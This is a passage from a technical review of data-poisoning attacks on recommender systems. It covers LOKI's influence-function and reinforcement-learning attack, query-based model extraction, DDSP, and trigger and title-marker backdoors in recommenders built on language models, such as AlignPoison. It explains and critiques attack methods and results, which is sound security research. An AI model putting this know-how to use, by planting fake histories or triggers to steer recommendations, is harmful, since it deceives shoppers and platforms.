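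Koh and Liang also save time by computing H⁻¹∇f once for each prediction of interest. Each training example then requires only its own gradient and a dot product. An attacker needs this saving to compare thousands of candidate sequences.

### When the estimate fails

The formula describes a very small change to the data, but an attacker usually makes a larger one. Suppose the attacker plants 60 choices of the novel in the example above. Adding up 60 separate estimates gives a change of 3, but the true change is ln(80/20) = 1.39. By this estimate, the novel overtakes the canister after 28 planted choices, but it actually takes 60 to draw level. The formula ignores that each planted choice has less pull as the model assigns it a higher probability, and that the planted choices add resistance of their own.

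An attacker can tolerate some of this error, because they only need to know which of two sequences works better. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) reports that for convex losses, which have a single valley, influence functions stay accurate even for large groups of examples. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) develops a more precise formula for groups. LOKI uses the simpler formula, although its main experiment plants about 9,400 examples, counting 14 per fake user.

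The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so retraining can end in a different local minimum from the one where the estimate began. Koh and Liang tested the estimate on a small image classifier with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training. Its Hessian was not safely invertible, so they damped it by adding a constant to the curvature. The predicted and actual changes in loss still correlated at 0.86 across the 100 most influential training images.

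Basu and colleagues got much worse results with larger networks. They compared estimated and actual effects by rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings of the training examples match. For handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 with a small network like Koh and Liang's and 0.22 with ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. Training settings also mattered. For a tiny network that classifies flowers, the correlation was 0.97 when it was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it.

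In Basu and colleagues' test on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. But the model's training was unfinished. When they trained it for two more passes over the same data, with no example removed, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. A change of that size can hide the effect of any single example, so the retrained models are a poor standard for judging the estimates. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) later re-examined how researchers validate influence functions.

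None of these tests involved recommenders. Zhang and colleagues attacked two shallow models, which is the more favourable case, but even matrix factorization has a non-convex loss. Rotating all the user and item vectors by the same angle leaves every score unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction and the Hessian has no inverse without damping. Zhang and colleagues do not mention damping or compare any estimated effect with the result of retraining. Their only evidence for the estimator is indirect: the performance of the finished attack.

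### Choosing items one step at a time

There are about 10⁶¹ ways to choose 15 items in order from a catalogue of 12,101. LOKI simplifies the choice by sorting the items into groups. The target items form one group, and the items the target users have already chosen form another. A clustering algorithm groups the remaining items by similar properties. At each step, LOKI chooses a group and then draws an item from it. With 12 groups, for example, there are about 10¹⁶ possible sequences of groups. Zhang and colleagues argue that little is lost this way, because a fake history does not have to follow one exact pattern of items to work.

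The program that chooses the groups is trained by reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives rewards and gradually comes to prefer the actions that lead to more reward. Each action is the choice of the next group, and the program bases that choice on the state, which is the list of groups chosen so far. The reward is the influence function's estimate of how much the planted data raise the target items' scores for the target users. LOKI averages this estimate over the local models, with weights that the attacker sets by hand.

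LOKI learns through a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the Q-value of each possible action. The Q-value is the total reward expected from taking that action and choosing the best actions afterwards, with later rewards counting less. Suppose that adding a camping item brings an immediate reward of 0.1, and that the best next action has a Q-value of 0.5. If each step counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, training moves the camping item's Q-value towards 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. LOKI can thus learn to include a tent purchase that brings little immediate reward but makes the later purchase of the novel more effective.

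The network represents the state by passing the earlier groups in order through a recurrent layer. During training, it usually takes the action with the highest Q-value but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring. It also stores past steps and learns from samples of them. *Towards Robust Recommendation* notes that attacks of this kind still need a lot of data and can be unstable to train.

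The reward doesn't fully match the attacker's real goal, because a fake sequence earns a reward for lifting a target item from 5,000th place to 500th, where no user sees it.

### What the experiment measured

Zhang and colleagues tested LOKI on a dataset of 146,031 recorded actions on Amazon beauty products. They attacked two recommenders. BPRMF is a matrix factorization model trained by Bayesian Personalized Ranking, and it ignores the order of purchases. FPMC combines matrix factorization with a Markov chain, which learns the order in which items tend to follow each other. The tests used 20 target items and 20 target users. The number of fake users was 3 percent of the number of real users, and each fake user had 15 actions. Each recommendation list contained ten items.

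On average, LOKI's display rate was more than eight times that of the best baseline. The baselines were random fillers and fake co-visits with popular items. Against FPMC, LOKI's display rate was about 0.055.

That rate amounts to about 22 successes among 400 pairs of a target user and a target item (20 × 20), if Zhang and colleagues averaged over the target items, as their term "averaged display rate" suggests. At most 200 pairs could succeed, because the 20 recommendation lists had ten places each. An eightfold lead would mean that the best baseline succeeded with about three pairs. With so few successes, a couple of lucky placements could change the ratio a good deal, and Zhang and colleagues describe no repeated runs. But LOKI beat the baselines at every budget tested, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

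The budget that Zhang and colleagues describe as scant was the largest they tested. They tried fake-user shares of 0.5, 1 and 3 percent, and 3 percent comes to about 670 accounts on this dataset. They also tried up to 15 actions per account, more than twice the real users' average of 6.5. Together, the fake users would add about 10,000 actions, or 7 percent of the original total. Zhang and colleagues argue that a platform would not notice, because the distribution of history lengths looks similar before and after the attack. This is a weak test because a platform can also look at which items the accounts chose.

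LOKI has a group of items that the target users already chose, which neither baseline uses. An attacker might have done well simply by filling each fake history with random items from this group and adding the target item, without an influence function or reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues did not test this rule, so their experiment can't separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of knowing what the target users like.

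### How practical the attack is

LOKI is practical in that it needs neither the victim's parameters nor a platform that retrains on demand. But all three parts of the attack depend on having every user's history. The attacker trains the local recommenders on these histories, computes the Hessian from them, and uses the target users' past choices to build the item groups. Every part would work less well with only some of the histories.

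Zhang and colleagues also claim that the attack transfers to an unknown model, but their experiment may not have tested this. They say that they followed a "leave-one-out strategy", which would normally mean that the simulator contained every model type except the victim's. But in the next sentence they describe the simulator as "the aggregation of all the methods". If that includes the victim's type, the attacker practised on a close copy of the victim, trained on the same real data, and the experiment would resemble a white-box attack more than a black-box one.

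The paper does not make clear which reading is right. If the methods were only the two recommenders the paper describes, both readings cause problems. Leaving out the victim's type would leave a single model, so the test would not have involved an ensemble. A true leave-one-out test would be possible with more models in the simulator, but the paper does not list any others. Zhang and colleagues also did not compare attacks with and without the victim's type in the simulator, so they did not measure how much not knowing the victim weakens the attack.

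It is unclear how many datasets and models Zhang and colleagues tested. Their abstract describes experiments on two datasets and four recommendation models, but the body of the preprint covers only one dataset and two models, as does the version they published at the Web Conference in 2020. *A Survey of Poisoning Attacks and Countermeasures in Recommender Systems* also lists one dataset for the paper. The missing experiments may have gone into the journal version, *LOKI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which reports that the attack outperformed the existing method on multiple datasets and against four recommenders. It also discusses which users and items are vulnerable and evaluates anomaly detection as a defence. The eightfold lead and the display rate of 0.055 come from the conference paper, so they are based on one dataset and two models.

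### Learning from the victim's own responses

An attacker can avoid both the simulator and the influence function by training the attack on the victim itself. *PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) also uses reinforcement learning, but it injects fake behaviour into the recommender under attack and takes its rewards from the recommender's actual response. Song and colleagues report good results across eight recommendation algorithms and four datasets, with very limited knowledge of the victim.

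Their program simplifies the choice of items with a binary tree. It starts at the root and goes left or right at each fork until it reaches an item, so choosing from a catalogue of 12,101 items takes at most 14 steps. LOKI's groups also simplify the choice, but a tree lets the program learn about individual items. *Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on News Recommendation System by Content Perturbation* (2022) uses two such trees, one to choose an article from a reader's history and another to choose what to change in it.

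PoisonRec needs feedback from the victim recommender over many attempts. In a laboratory, the researcher can retrain the recommender after each one. On a platform that retrains once a day, 1,000 attempts would take almost three years, and the platform could find the fake accounts left by failed attempts. Zhang and colleagues chose a simulator for this reason. LOKI therefore needs less feedback, but its attacker has to guess what kind of model the victim is. Neither attack, as published, is realistic against a shop that limits feedback and keeps most histories private.

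### Are richer models easier to steer?

LOKI's lead over the baselines was larger against FPMC than against BPRMF. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model that can capture more complicated patterns gives the attacker more to exploit, because it can learn the patterns the attacker plants.

This makes sense for the order of purchases, which can affect only a model that uses order. BPRMF treats a fake user who buys a tent just before the novel the same as one who buys the tent first and the novel much later. FPMC can learn that the novel tends to follow the tent, and then recommend the novel to real customers who have just bought a tent.

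Still, two models are too few to establish a trend, and sparse data could also explain why FPMC was easier to steer. The dataset contains at most about 124,000 steps from one purchase to the next, or about ten per item. A few dozen fake users who all buy the novel straight after the same tent would outnumber the real customers who bought that tent. If so, FPMC would resist better on a site with more purchases per item, and a richer model with plenty of data might not be especially vulnerable. Attacking the same models on sparse and dense data would help distinguish the two explanations.

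A recommender that uses more of a user's history isn't easier for every attacker to poison. SASRec can use the whole history, while FPMC's Markov chain uses only the latest step, but random and popular filler items barely affected SASRec in experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

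## Attacks by someone who sees only part of the data

LOKI requires every user's history, but later attacks need less data. Yue and colleagues use no real histories but send thousands of queries to the victim model. *Poisoning Self-supervised Learning Based Sequential Recommendations* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that sends no queries and doesn't require knowledge of the model's architecture. Zhao and colleagues use only the histories that some users publish, and they try to promote the target item without noticeably worsening the other recommendations.

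### Copying the victim through queries

In model extraction, an attacker trains a local copy of a model on its answers to queries and can then use the copy as a surrogate. In the attack by Yue and colleagues, the attacker submits a history of one random item and gets back the victim model's top 100 recommendations. The attacker draws an item from that list, adds it to the history, and submits the longer history, repeating this until the history has 50 or 200 items. The result looks fairly realistic because the victim model recommended each item after the first based on the ones before it.

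The victim returns an order but no scores, so the copy has to learn from ranks. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the copy's scores for the victim's recommendations, in the victim's order, and let n₁, n₂ and so on be its scores for random items. The loss averages two kinds of penalty:

max(0, s_(k+1) − s_k + λ₁) and max(0, n_k − s_k + λ₂).

The first penalises the copy unless it scores each recommendation above the next one by at least a margin λ₁. The second penalises it unless it scores recommendations above random items by at least a margin λ₂. For example, if λ₁ is 0.5 and the copy gives the victim's first two recommendations 2.0 and 1.8, the first penalty for that pair is 1.8 − 2.0 + 0.5 = 0.3.

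Yue and colleagues copied SASRec, NARM (a recurrent network with attention) and BERT4Rec (a self-attention model that reads histories in both directions). They used data from MovieLens-1M, the video game shop Steam, and Amazon beauty products. Copies with the victim's architecture, trained on 5,000 generated histories, were on average about 95 percent as accurate as the originals. But a copy can be accurate without making the same recommendations. On MovieLens-1M, a copy of SASRec trained on random query histories had an HR@10 of 0.796, and one trained on histories that followed the victim's recommendations had 0.802. The first shared 52 percent of its top ten with the victim, and the second shared 66 percent.

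Sparse data made the victim model harder to copy. On the beauty data, which had 54,542 items, the copy of SASRec shared only 36 percent of its top ten with the victim. After Yue and colleagues removed users and items with fewer than five actions, the overlap rose to 65 percent. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture would do best to guess NARM, which averaged 60 percent overlap across victims and datasets.

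The attack needs more access than the figure of 5,000 queries suggests. Yue and colleagues count each history as one query, but the victim returns a list after every item, so 5,000 queries with 200-item histories produce about a million lists. If a shop recommends only to registered users, each history might also need its own account. The attacker would then need 5,000 accounts to copy the MovieLens-1M model and only 60 to poison it. More recent extraction attacks, cited in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026), start from a few real examples or use large language models.

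Once they have the copy, Yue and colleagues write fake histories in which every other item is a target. Between the targets they put items that the copy rates as unlikely to appear with them, so that the victim learns to recommend a target even after unrelated items. Unlike a fake user who imitates a camper, these fake users choose unrelated items, but they make up for this lack of precision by choosing the targets many times.

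With 25 target items and 1 percent fake users, the targets' average NDCG@10 on the beauty data rose from 0.066 to 0.240. Yue and colleagues ranked each target against only 100 random items, a test in which a random order would score about 0.045. On MovieLens-1M, the attack on SASRec raised the least popular targets from 0.008 to 0.032, which is still below the score for a random order.

### Poisoning self-supervised pre-training

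Some recommenders first train on tasks made from users' histories, such as recognising that two altered versions of a history come from the same user. This self-supervised pre-training can help when data are sparse, but Wang and colleagues argue that it also creates a new way to attack the recommender.

The attack creates the fake histories with a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network, the generator, produces histories and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns to produce histories that the discriminator classifies as real, so they become more realistic. The generator also treats the target item as the item to predict, so every history includes it. The attack still needs some real histories to train the discriminator.

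Wang and colleagues report that the system recommended the target item to real users thousands of times as often after the attack. The size of this increase depends mostly on how often the system recommended the item before. An item that goes from reaching one user in 100,000 to one in 100 reaches 1,000 times as many people, but still few overall. Zhao and colleagues later tested the same attack against SASRec, using an unpopular beauty product as the target. The product's HR@10 rose from 0.0001 to 0.0245, or from about 2 users to about 550 out of 22,363.

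The attack works against SASRec, which has no self-supervised task, so it evidently doesn't depend on one. It did slightly better against CL4SRec, which has such a task, than against SASRec on the beauty and sports data, and slightly worse on the toys data. These results provide little evidence that self-supervision adds a weakness, though it still may.

Wang and colleagues also describe their attack as hard to detect. But in one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, on the beauty data, the attack cut CL4SRec's accuracy (HR@10) from 0.0756 to 0.0372, a drop that a shop would surely notice. CL4SRec's accuracy barely changed on the other two datasets, so the attack may have gone wrong in that test.

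### Why the usual attack loss demotes good recommendations

Zhao and colleagues call their attack DDSP, for "Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Sequential Poisoning". It starts from a problem in the losses that earlier attacks minimise. One common loss takes every item i in a user's top-K list and compares it with the target t:

σ(Δ), with Δ = u·i − u·t.

The loss falls as the target's score rises past the score of item i. Its gradient with respect to t is −σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))u, and its gradient with respect to i is the same with the opposite sign. A training step therefore gives

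new t = t + ασ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))u,

new i = i − ασ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))u.

The target moves towards the user, and the item that the user would have liked moves away by the same amount.

In the example of the camper at (0.8, 0.3), the gas canister scores 0.92, the headlamp 0.78 and the crime novel 0.35. Suppose the list has one place, which the canister holds. Δ is 0.57, so the factor σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) is 0.23. With a learning rate of 1, the novel's score rises to 0.52 and the canister's falls to 0.75, below the headlamp's. The headlamp takes the canister's place on the list, so the camper loses the best recommendation and the novel still isn't recommended.

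Tang and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the target's probability as their loss, and it has the same side effect. Its gradient with respect to any other item i is p_i u, where p_i is the probability the model gives that item. The items the user likes most have the highest probabilities, so they move away from u the fastest.

Zhao and colleagues replace these losses with the squared difference Δ². The steps become

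new t = t + 2αΔu,

new i = i − 2αΔu.

They describe this as promoting both items, but under their formula the canister's score still falls as long as it is higher than the novel's. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first step is nearly the same as the one above. The two losses differ later. When the two scores are equal, the squared loss no longer changes them, whereas the factor in the usual loss is at its maximum of 0.25. If the novel gets ahead, the squared loss raises the canister's score again, while the usual loss keeps lowering it.

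On its own, the squared loss would bring the canister and the novel to 0.635, halfway between their starting scores, and the headlamp would outscore them. DDSP therefore trains the surrogate on the ordinary recommendation loss at the same time. That loss raises the canister's score because campers buy it, and the squared loss raises the novel's score with it. A third term, with a weight of 0.01, moves the target's vector towards items on users' lists and away from the rest of the catalogue. Because the losses now conflict less, DDSP can minimise their sum directly instead of solving a nested optimisation problem.

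This derivation applies only to the surrogate. The victim is not trained to minimise the attack loss, so its good recommendations get worse only if it learns the surrogate's distorted preferences from the fake histories. The derivation is a reason to expect less damage from DDSP, but only an experiment can measure the damage to the victim.

Li, Di and Chen (2022), in *Revisiting Injective Attacks on Recommender Systems*, found another weakness in the usual losses. The slope of the logarithmic loss with respect to the target's score has size 1 − p_t, where p_t is the target's probability for a given user, so the users least interested in the target have the most influence on the attack. On the film-rating dataset MovieLens-100K, the attack by Tang and colleagues focused mostly on such users, but almost none of them were recommended the target. Li, Di and Chen give more weight to users who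 are already close to being recommended the target.

### Keeping the fake histories varied

DDSP generates fake histories from its surrogate much as Yue and colleagues query the victim. It starts with a random item, gets a list of recommendations and picks the next item from that list. But the surrogate has learned to recommend the target to almost everyone, so this procedure would pick the target again and again. The repetition would look suspicious and waste actions that could have linked the target to other items.

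Zhao and colleagues therefore choose each item by re-ranking the list. They score a candidate history as

(1 − λ) × average relevance + λ × average distance between its items,

where relevance is the surrogate's score and distance is measured between item vectors. Take λ = 0.3 and a history that begins with a tent. If adding a second tent gives an average relevance of 0.9 and a distance of 0.1, the history scores 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. A lantern with an average relevance of 0.8 and a distance of 0.7 brings it to 0.56 + 0.21 = 0.77, so the lantern wins. The greedy version of DDSP keeps only the best history at each step. The stronger version uses beam search, which keeps several partial histories and chooses among them at the end.

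The published algorithm also removes items already in the history from the list of candidates, which is enough to prevent exact repeats. The distance term adds variety among the items that appear next to the target. Too much variety weakens the attack, because those items then have little to do with each other.

The attacker alternates between generating fake histories and retraining the surrogate on both the fake and the published histories. When the loss stops falling, the attacker injects the latest fake histories into the victim's data. DDSP never queries the victim.

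### What DDSP gained and what it cost

Zhao and colleagues trained the surrogate, a SASRec model, on 10 percent of the real interactions. On the beauty data, their 1 percent of fake users came to about 224 accounts with nine actions each, which is a far smaller budget than LOKI's largest.

With SASRec as the victim, the beam-search version raised the target item's HR@10 on the beauty data from 0.0001 to 0.0429, which put the target in the top ten for about 960 users. The recommender's HR@10 for the items users actually chose next fell from 0.0770 to 0.0732. On the sports data, the target reached the top ten for 5.9 percent of users, compared with 3.6 percent for the item the user actually chose next.

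The stealth result is less convincing. Random injection left the target at 0.0001 and still lowered the recommender's HR@10 to 0.0730, compared with 0.0732 for DDSP and 0.0727 for CLeaR, the attack from *Unveiling Vulnerabilities*. The difference between DDSP and CLeaR is about 11 users, and Zhao and colleagues report averages over five runs without the variation between runs. Most of the lost accuracy may come from adding 224 unusual accounts of any kind. The shop would also find a 5 percent drop hard to interpret, because it has no clean model trained on the same day for comparison.

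The parts of DDSP contributed unequally. On the sports data with SASRec, the squared loss alone brought the target's HR@10 to 0.0348. Adding the term that separates the target from unrelated items raised it to 0.0461, and greedy re-ranking for variety raised it to 0.0546. On the toys data, the first two versions scored 0.0406 and 0.0410. The paper gives the full greedy version's score as 0.0402 in one place and 0.0440 in another, so it isn't clear whether re-ranking helped there. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the squared loss with one that only requires the target to rank above the last item on the list, and both promotion and accuracy were worse.

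### What carries over from surrogate to victim

The update rule for Bayesian Personalized Ranking suggests what a surrogate has to get right. A fake user with vector u moves the target by α(1 − σ(Δ))u, so the target's score for a real user with vector v changes by

α(1 − σ(Δ)) u·v.

The attacker wants fake histories whose vectors have large dot products with those of many real users. The surrogate model therefore has to identify correctly which histories are similar. Its vectors don't have to match the victim's, because rotating all the vectors together leaves their dot products unchanged. Its top ten items for each user don't have to match either, because two models trained on similar data can place the same users close together even if they rank items differently.

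An experiment by Yue and colleagues fits this account. They repeated their poisoning attack using the victim itself instead of the copy and got about the same results. They concluded that the method of writing fake histories might limit the attack more than the quality of the copy does. Their evasion attack depended much more on the copy. With NARM, the evasion attack built on the copy was 95 percent as effective as the one built on the victim on MovieLens-1M, but only 56 percent as effective on the beauty data. An evasion attack exploits the exact parameters of a finished model, whereas a poisoned model gets new parameters when it retrains.

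Zhao and colleagues tested transfer by using a SASRec surrogate against CL4SRec. The table gives the target's HR@10.

| Attack | Beauty, SASRec | Beauty, CL4SRec | Sports, SASRec | Sports, CL4SRec | Toys, SASRec | Toys, CL4SRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLeaR | 0.0351 | 0.0034 | 0.0298 | 0.0185 | 0.0226 | 0.0197 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.0245 | 0.0267 | 0.0287 | 0.0327 | 0.0430 | 0.0406 |
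| DDSP, beam search | 0.0429 | 0.0317 | 0.0594 | 0.0407 | 0.0466 | 0.0432 |

The beauty data was the only dataset on which CLeaR lost much more of its effect than DDSP when the victim changed. There, CLeaR lost nine-tenths of its effect and DDSP lost about a quarter. On the sports data, CLeaR kept 62 percent and DDSP kept 69 percent, and on the toys data, CLeaR kept 87 percent and DDSP kept 93 percent.

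The result is also hard to explain, because CLeaR targets recommenders that use contrastive learning, such as CL4SRec. Contrastive learning trains a model to recognise altered versions of the same data. Zhao and colleagues say that CLeaR doesn't fully account for the order of items, but that would also hurt it against SASRec.

CLeaR's performance has varied in other tests too. In *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested attackers who had 25 percent of the data on non-sequential recommenders. Against SimGCL, a contrastive model trained on the Douban dataset, the targets' HR@50 was 0.0048 with CLeaR and 0.0108 with random injection. CLeaR's designers focused on a white-box attacker, and the method may depend on details that a surrogate trained on partial data gets wrong.

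The test of DDSP was fairly easy in one respect, because CL4SRec uses the same kind of self-attention encoder as SASRec and mainly adds a training task. A recurrent victim model such as NARM would have been a harder test.

### One target item and three small catalogues

DDSP's main results all use one target item per dataset, chosen from the least popular group, where poisoning tends to have the largest relative effect. The attack by Yue and colleagues raised the NDCG@10 of popular targets by 31 percent on average, and that of unpopular ones by more than 1,000 percent. The choice of item matters even among unpopular ones, because a product close to the tastes of a large group of shoppers is easier to promote than one that appeals to no particular group. With only one target per dataset, Zhao and colleagues can't measure that variation.

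Experiments with several targets have found smaller gains. Li, Di and Chen promoted five random films on MovieLens-1M with 1 percent fake users and counted a success if any of the five appeared in a user's top ten. Against a matrix factorization model, their attack raised the success rate from 0.0195 to 0.0286, a gain of about 55 users. Qiao and colleagues promoted five unpopular films on the same dataset, and the best attack they tested reached an HR@50 of 0.0083. These figures don't contradict DDSP's, because the recommenders in both studies ignore the order of items and films have far more data than beauty products. But they suggest that not every attack with 1 percent fake users will reach 4 percent of users.

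The Amazon datasets are small, with 19,412 to 35,598 users each, and Zhao and colleagues removed every user and item with fewer than five interactions. This filtering excluded new and very obscure products, whose sellers have the most to gain from an attack.

The datasets also make attacks with partial data look easier than they probably are. All the data comes from public customer interactions, so the 90 percent the attacker can't see is the same kind of data as the 10 percent the attacker has. A real shop also trains on clicks and on purchases that nobody reviews. People who write reviews may shop differently from those who don't, so a surrogate trained only on reviewers' histories could misidentify which histories resemble those of other customers.

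## Poisoning recommenders built on language models and item codes

The recommenders covered so far represent each item only by a learned vector. Some newer ones use language models, neural networks that read and write text in small units called tokens. Some of these read item titles in a prompt, the instructions given to the model. Others, called generative recommenders, generate a code for the recommended item one token at a time. Both kinds learn from users' histories, so fake users can still poison them. If a model reads titles, sellers can also influence it without fake users, because they write the titles.

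### Titles in a prompt

Ning, Fan and Li (2025), in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*, attack TALLRec and LLaRA, two general-purpose language models trained further on users' choices. Both read item titles. TALLRec takes the titles a user liked and disliked, and outputs yes or no for whether the user will like another item. LLaRA takes the user's history, a list of candidates, and item vectors from a conventional recommender, and picks one candidate.

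SASRec doesn't use titles, so it would treat the crime novel from the earlier examples the same way under any title. A language model might connect a novel called "Murder at the Campsite" with tents before any camper has bought it. Editing a title changes the training examples that contain the item, which is data poisoning. It also changes the model's input when it makes a recommendation, which could affect the recommendation even if the model were never retrained. Most experiments measure the two effects together.

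### Items as short codes

Working with item titles takes a lot of computation, and a language model may recommend an item that doesn't exist. *Topology-Aware Tokenization for Generative Recommendation* (2026) gives these as reasons to replace titles with semantic IDs, which are short codes computed from an item's content. The TIGER system introduced this approach, according to *From Interests to Semantic IDs* (2026).

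The usual method turns an item's description into a vector and then approximates the vector in stages. In the earlier example, the vectors were (1.0, 0.4) for the gas canister, (0.9, 0.2) for the headlamp and (0.1, 0.9) for the crime novel. The first codebook, a list of reference vectors, has entry 1 at (0.9, 0.3) and entry 2 at (0.2, 0.8). Each item's first token is the number of the closest entry, which is 1 for the canister and the headlamp and 2 for the novel. Subtracting that entry from the item's vector leaves remainders of (0.1, 0.1), (0, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1), which a second codebook encodes. If the second codebook contains those three vectors in that order, the canister's code is 1-1, the headlamp's is 1-2 and the novel's is 2-3.

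To recommend an item, the model predicts the first token from the user's history, then the second token from the history and the first token. The item's probability is the product of the two token probabilities. For a camper, the model might give 1 a probability of 0.9 as the first token. If the second token is 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.3, the canister gets 0.54 and the headlamp 0.27. The novel can't get more than 0.1, whatever the probability of its second token. *Difficulty-Aware Semantic-ID Optimization for Generative Recommendation* (2026) notes that a wrong early token leads the model into the wrong branch of the catalogue, and that later tokens are unlikely to correct the error.

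An attacker promoting the novel to campers therefore mainly has to change the first token. A target that shares its first token with camping gear should be easier to promote, and promoting the novel may also promote other books. These predictions follow from the design, and nobody seems to have tested them.

The platform computes each item's code once and keeps it in a fixed table, as *Faithful Evaluation of Semantic-ID Tokenizers for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes, so a seller can't change the code by editing the item's title later. A seller could still write a new product's description so that it gets a code close to that of a bestseller.

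### Tying a target to a trigger

An attacker may want to reach users at a particular moment, such as just after they buy a popular tent. A conditional attack raises the target item's ranking only when a trigger, here the tent, is in the user's history. Yang, Gong and Cai's fake co-visits worked similarly, with anchor items in place of triggers. *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes conditional attacks on recommenders that treat users and items as a network, so such attacks aren't limited to language models.

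Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *AlignPoison*, tested poisoning on a generative recommender that uses the 1.5-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5 and represents items with three-token codes. Their attacker can add fake histories, see the catalogue and query the recommender, but can't see real histories or edit item descriptions. They chose targets from the least popular fifth of the items and gave each target its own trigger from the 20 most popular. They used data on Amazon's industrial and office products and on MicroLens's short videos.

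In a first experiment, fake histories made up 1 percent of the training histories. Fake histories of random items followed by the target raised the target's top-10 rate on the industrial products by 0.1 percentage points. When Zhang, Duan and colleagues put the trigger just before the target, the rate rose by 43.3 points.

These rates count only histories that end in the trigger. Zhang, Duan and colleagues took test histories that contained the trigger, cut them off at that point and checked whether the poisoned model's top ten included the target. They then subtracted the clean model's rate on the same histories. If 2 percent of a shop's users have just chosen the trigger, a lift of 43.3 points means that about 0.9 percent of all users are recommended the target because of the attack. The test also favors the attack, because each test history ends with the trigger, the item that comes just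 before the target in the fake histories. The researchers report no result for users who chose the trigger a few purchases ago.

In the experiments on fake co-occurrence, placing random items alongside the target hardly affected SASRec. Here, every fake history for a target ends in the same two items, so the random items before them matter much less.

If the 1 percent refers to the 36,619 training examples for industrial products, it comes to about 370 fake histories, or about 18 for each of 20 triggers. The triggers appear hundreds or thousands of times in the real data, but users go on from them to many different items. The tenth most common next item may follow a trigger only a handful of times, so 18 fake histories could be enough to put the attacker's item ahead of it.

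### Choosing what comes before the trigger

AlignPoison, the full attack, also chooses the items before the trigger, called the prefix. A fake history is most useful if many real users reach the same point and the model then recommends the target to them. The attacker can't observe either of these directly, so AlignPoison uses two signals from the recommender's answers to queries:

- Decoding alignment is how high the clean model ranks the trigger after the prefix. A high rank suggests that real users often go from those items to the trigger.
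- Prefix popularity is how often the prefix items turn up in the lists that the recommender returns.

AlignPoison discards any prefix after which the trigger isn't on the returned list. It scores each remaining prefix Q as

U(Q) = φ(rank of the trigger after Q)^a × popularity(Q)^b,

where φ is a function that falls as the rank gets worse, and a and b set how much each signal counts. Because the score is a product, a popular prefix that seldom leads to the trigger scores low, as does a well-aligned prefix that hardly anyone follows.

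The attacker then divides the fake histories among the prefixes in proportion to exp(U(Q)/α). For example, two prefixes with scores of 1 and 0.5 get 73 and 27 percent of the histories when α = 0.5, 99 and 1 percent when α = 0.1, and 56 and 44 percent when α = 2. On the office products, 0.5 worked best. Lower values put too many of the histories on a few prefixes, and higher values made too little use of the scores.

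The table shows the increase in the target's top-10 rate, in percentage points. The baselines in the third and fourth columns all put the trigger just before the target and differ only in how they choose the prefix.

| Data and share of poison | Random items, no trigger | Random items, then trigger | Best baseline with trigger | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial, 0.5% | 0.3 | 19.9 | 22.7 | 36.7 |
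| Industrial, 1% | 0.1 | 43.3 | 43.9 | 52.4 |
| Office, 0.5% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Office, 1% | 0.0 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens, 0.5% | 0.0 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 23.2 |
| MicroLens, 1% | 1.3 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

Most of the effect comes from the trigger. Choosing the prefix helps most when the attacker has few fake histories. On the office products, the advantage almost disappears at 1 percent, where AlignPoison did slightly worse than random prefixes on the top-3 and top-5 rates. This is probably because, with enough different random prefixes, the model learns to respond to the trigger regardless of the prefix, so the trigger works after any history.

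Alignment matters more than popularity when choosing prefixes. On the office products, the target's top-3 rate rose by 16.6 points with both signals, 11.2 with alignment alone and 4.8 with popularity alone. Random prefixes with the same 0.5 percent of poison raised it by 10.0 points, more than prefixes chosen by popularity alone.

The exact margins are uncertain. On the industrial products, every figure for two of the baselines is a multiple of 1/75, which would fit a test set of 75 histories. In that case, AlignPoison's 14-point lead at 0.5 percent is about ten histories. On MicroLens, doubling the poison made the random prefixes less effective, which also suggests considerable noise. But AlignPoison led in the top ten in all six comparisons, and noise could not plausibly explain the difference between 0.1 and 43.3.

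Finding good prefixes took few queries. On MicroLens, a search limited to 100 queries gave a lift of 22.5 points, close to the 23.2 from the full search. The attack also worked with a small Llama model in place of Qwen, raising the top-10 rate by 18.7 points, compared with 13.6 for random prefixes.

In one test history, a user had bought cutting oil, a digital angle gauge and then the trigger item, a digital caliper. The gauge and the caliper are both measuring tools with codes that start with 104. The target was a metal hose clamp, whose code starts with 193. The clean model didn't include the clamp in its top 50 recommendations, but the poisoned model ranked it first, so the fake histories had changed the first token that the model generated after the caliper.

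Accuracy on histories that didn't end in a trigger stayed about the same for the Amazon products. On MicroLens, HR@10 for the items users actually chose fell from 0.06 to 0.04 with 0.5 percent poison. That is a loss of a third, though Zhang, Duan and colleagues call it minor. They don't report how often the poisoned model recommended the targets to users who hadn't chosen a trigger, so it isn't clear how much the attack depends on the trigger. The section on defences covers their tests of whether existing detectors would find the fake histories.

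### A marker in the title

A trigger can also be text in the title of the item the attacker wants to promote. In the attack by Ning and colleagues, a marker, such as an unusual character or the word "Ethereal", is added to the titles of several items. Fake users with random or copied histories then choose those items. The model learns that users choose a marked item regardless of what they bought before.

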